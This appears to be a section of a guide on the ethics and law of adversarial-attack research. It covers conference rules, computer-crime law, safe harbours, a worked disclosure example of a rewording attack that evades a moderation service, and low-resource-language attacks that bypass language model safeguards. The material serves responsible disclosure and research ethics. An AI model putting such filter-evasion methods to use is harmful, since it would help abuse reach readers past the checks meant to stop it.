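USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, has loosened its rules on ethics. For 2026, it required every final paper to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that the ethics analysis had to consider stakeholders, meaning everyone the research could affect. For 2027, the ethics appendix is recommended but optional, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). Reviewers can still reject a paper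 on ethical grounds.

USENIX Security still requires an open-science appendix, which can conflict with caution about releasing attack code. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who did not share their code and data publicly faced immediate rejection, even if their paper had already been accepted. The 2027 rules make an exception for "adversarial risk", but authors must explain what they are withholding and, if possible, let the reviewers see it. Authors may also warn companies while the paper is under review.

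Another leading conference, ACM CCS, based its 2026 guidance on that year's USENIX ethics policy. A team that moves its paper from one conference to the other may therefore have to add or drop an ethics section, even though the attack's risks are the same.

### Legal protection for testers

Lent and colleagues report that security researchers widely accept attacks on a copy of a model running on the tester's own computers, even when a licence forbids them. But testers are usually expected to get explicit consent before testing a service on another company's computers.

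In the United States, the main legal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation granted. Narayanan (2020), in *Research summary*, describes an analysis by Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert of how the law might apply to attacks on machine learning. On a broad reading, someone who breaches a service's terms of use may have committed an offence. A narrow reading covers only people who get around a technical barrier. The four expected the Supreme Court to prefer the narrow reading, and it largely did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

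Sending altered film reviews through a paid account is therefore less likely to be a crime than it seemed in 2020, although the company could still close the account or sue for breach of contract. Justice Department guidelines from 2022 also advise against prosecuting good-faith security research. These are instructions to prosecutors, not law, and their application to AI is uncertain. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, has asked the department to clarify this, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

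Companies can reduce the uncertainty with a safe harbour, a public promise that they authorise good-faith testing and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne (2026) published a standard version for AI systems in January, but it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. GitHub, for example, warns that its own safe harbour can't bind third parties. If a moderation service runs on another company's model, a tester may need permission from both companies.

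A 2024 review of seven leading AI developers found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. Some AI companies had suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws.

European Union law does more to make companies receive reports than to protect the people who send them. Longpre and colleagues explain that the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. EU policy also encourages legal immunity for researchers who follow an authorised disclosure process, but this does not give them a legal defence. A tester still has to check the national laws that apply to both the team and the service, and get written permission if it is unclear whether those laws allow the testing.

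### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a university team develops a general attack that rewords comments to get them past moderation filters. The attack works against four open models running on the team's own computers. The team then tries it on one company's moderation service, through an account whose terms allow testing. It submits 300 invented comments that never appear on any website. After people check the altered versions, 120 (40%) count as valid successes.

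The team stops testing because the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and the company doesn't need a more precise figure to act. The team then lists the people and organizations its next steps could affect: the company, the websites that use its service, readers who might see more abuse, operators of other filters with the same weakness, and people who write harmless comments, since a hurried repair might block more of their comments.

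Next, the team separates the general method from its findings about the product. Other operators need the method to test their own filters, but only the company needs the 120 successful comments and the settings that worked best against its service. The team puts those comments and settings in the private report, along with the test date, the model version, and how and from which country it accessed the model. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need these details but that most reporting forms don't ask for all of them.

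The team plans to submit its paper to USENIX Security on 26 January 2027 and sends the report the same day. A 90-day notice period would end on 26 April. The conference will publish the paper on 11 August, 197 days after the report, so the notice period would delay the team only if it wanted to post a preprint. The team decides not to post one before 26 April.

How much good this delay does depends on the repair. If attackers would make *n* attempts a day after publication, and the company needs *d* days to lower the success rate from *s*₀ to *s*₁, then publishing without notice lets through an extra

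*n* × *d* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁)

comments. With 1,000 attempts a day, 60 days of work and a fall from 40% to 10%, that is 18,000 comments. If the company can't lower the success rate, *s*₁ equals *s*₀ and the formula gives zero. Notice would then only postpone the harm, though it would still give websites time to hire moderators or limit how often one account can post.

If the company repairs the service, the team runs the attack again to generate new comments against the new version, because resending the old ones would make the repair look better than it is. If the company asks for another month and can show progress, the team can agree, since the paper won't appear until August. If the company never replies, the team contacts a CERT and publishes on schedule, because waiting indefinitely would let any company suppress research by ignoring its email. If attackers are already using the method,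 the team should warn operators at once, because secrecy then mainly protects the attackers.

In August, the team releases the code for the general method, set up to attack the four open models. It also releases altered texts for training detectors and the results of attacking one defence directly. It withholds the 120 comments and the settings for the company's service, but gives the reviewers confidential access to them. An attacker could still connect the code to the service with a few lines of programming, so the repair protects the service much more than withholding the files does.

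The team could reasonably delay releasing the code if the attack had beaten every commercial service they had permission to test and no defence had reduced its success, because more operators would need time to prepare. The team could publish the description first and share the code on request for six months. They would have to set the end date in advance so that the restriction didn't become permanent through neglect.

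### Languages with few speakers or resources

If the comments had been in Tibetan, the team would also have had to think about Tibetan speakers. English appeared in 97% of the papers Lent and colleagues examined, and only one dealt with a truly low-resource language. That paper was an earlier attack on Tibetan classifiers by the group behind HITL-GAT, the interactive system for building robustness tests.

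A lack of tests in one language can put every user at risk, not only those who speak it. Researchers have bypassed the safety features of language models by writing in languages the models handle badly. Tests in English won't reveal these weaknesses. Tibetan script, for instance, has many pairs of letters that readers easily confuse, and an attack can exploit them without using any method designed for English.

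Security testers don't normally ask permission to attack a model on a private computer, but researchers who work with small or marginalised languages increasingly seek the community's consent, even to use public data. They do so because outsiders have often used such languages as research material without benefiting their speakers. The team would need to decide whom to ask, since no single organisation can speak for everyone who uses Tibetan, and official representatives may not share the interests of people the government monitors.

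*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* deals with the sensitivity by choosing mild tasks, namely topic classification of news headlines and sentiment classification of sentences translated from Chinese. The code and 12 trained classifiers are public, and people had downloaded the classifiers more than 5,000 times by November 2025. The paper's ethics section requires users to apply the attacks "positively" and respect the licences, but these requirements can't stop someone who intends to ignore them. The section does not mention community consent.

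In a language with so few tools, releasing the classifiers may be riskier than releasing the attacks. A Tibetan sentiment classifier could save a government much of the work of building a system to sort opinions, while an English one adds almost nothing to what a government can already do. A team can't tell from download figures who took the classifiers or why. It could publish its attack code and test scores but share the trained classifiers only on request, after asking several groups of speakers what they would want to protect. If attackers were already using the language to get past filters, the team could privately warn the affected companies while it was still consulting speakers.
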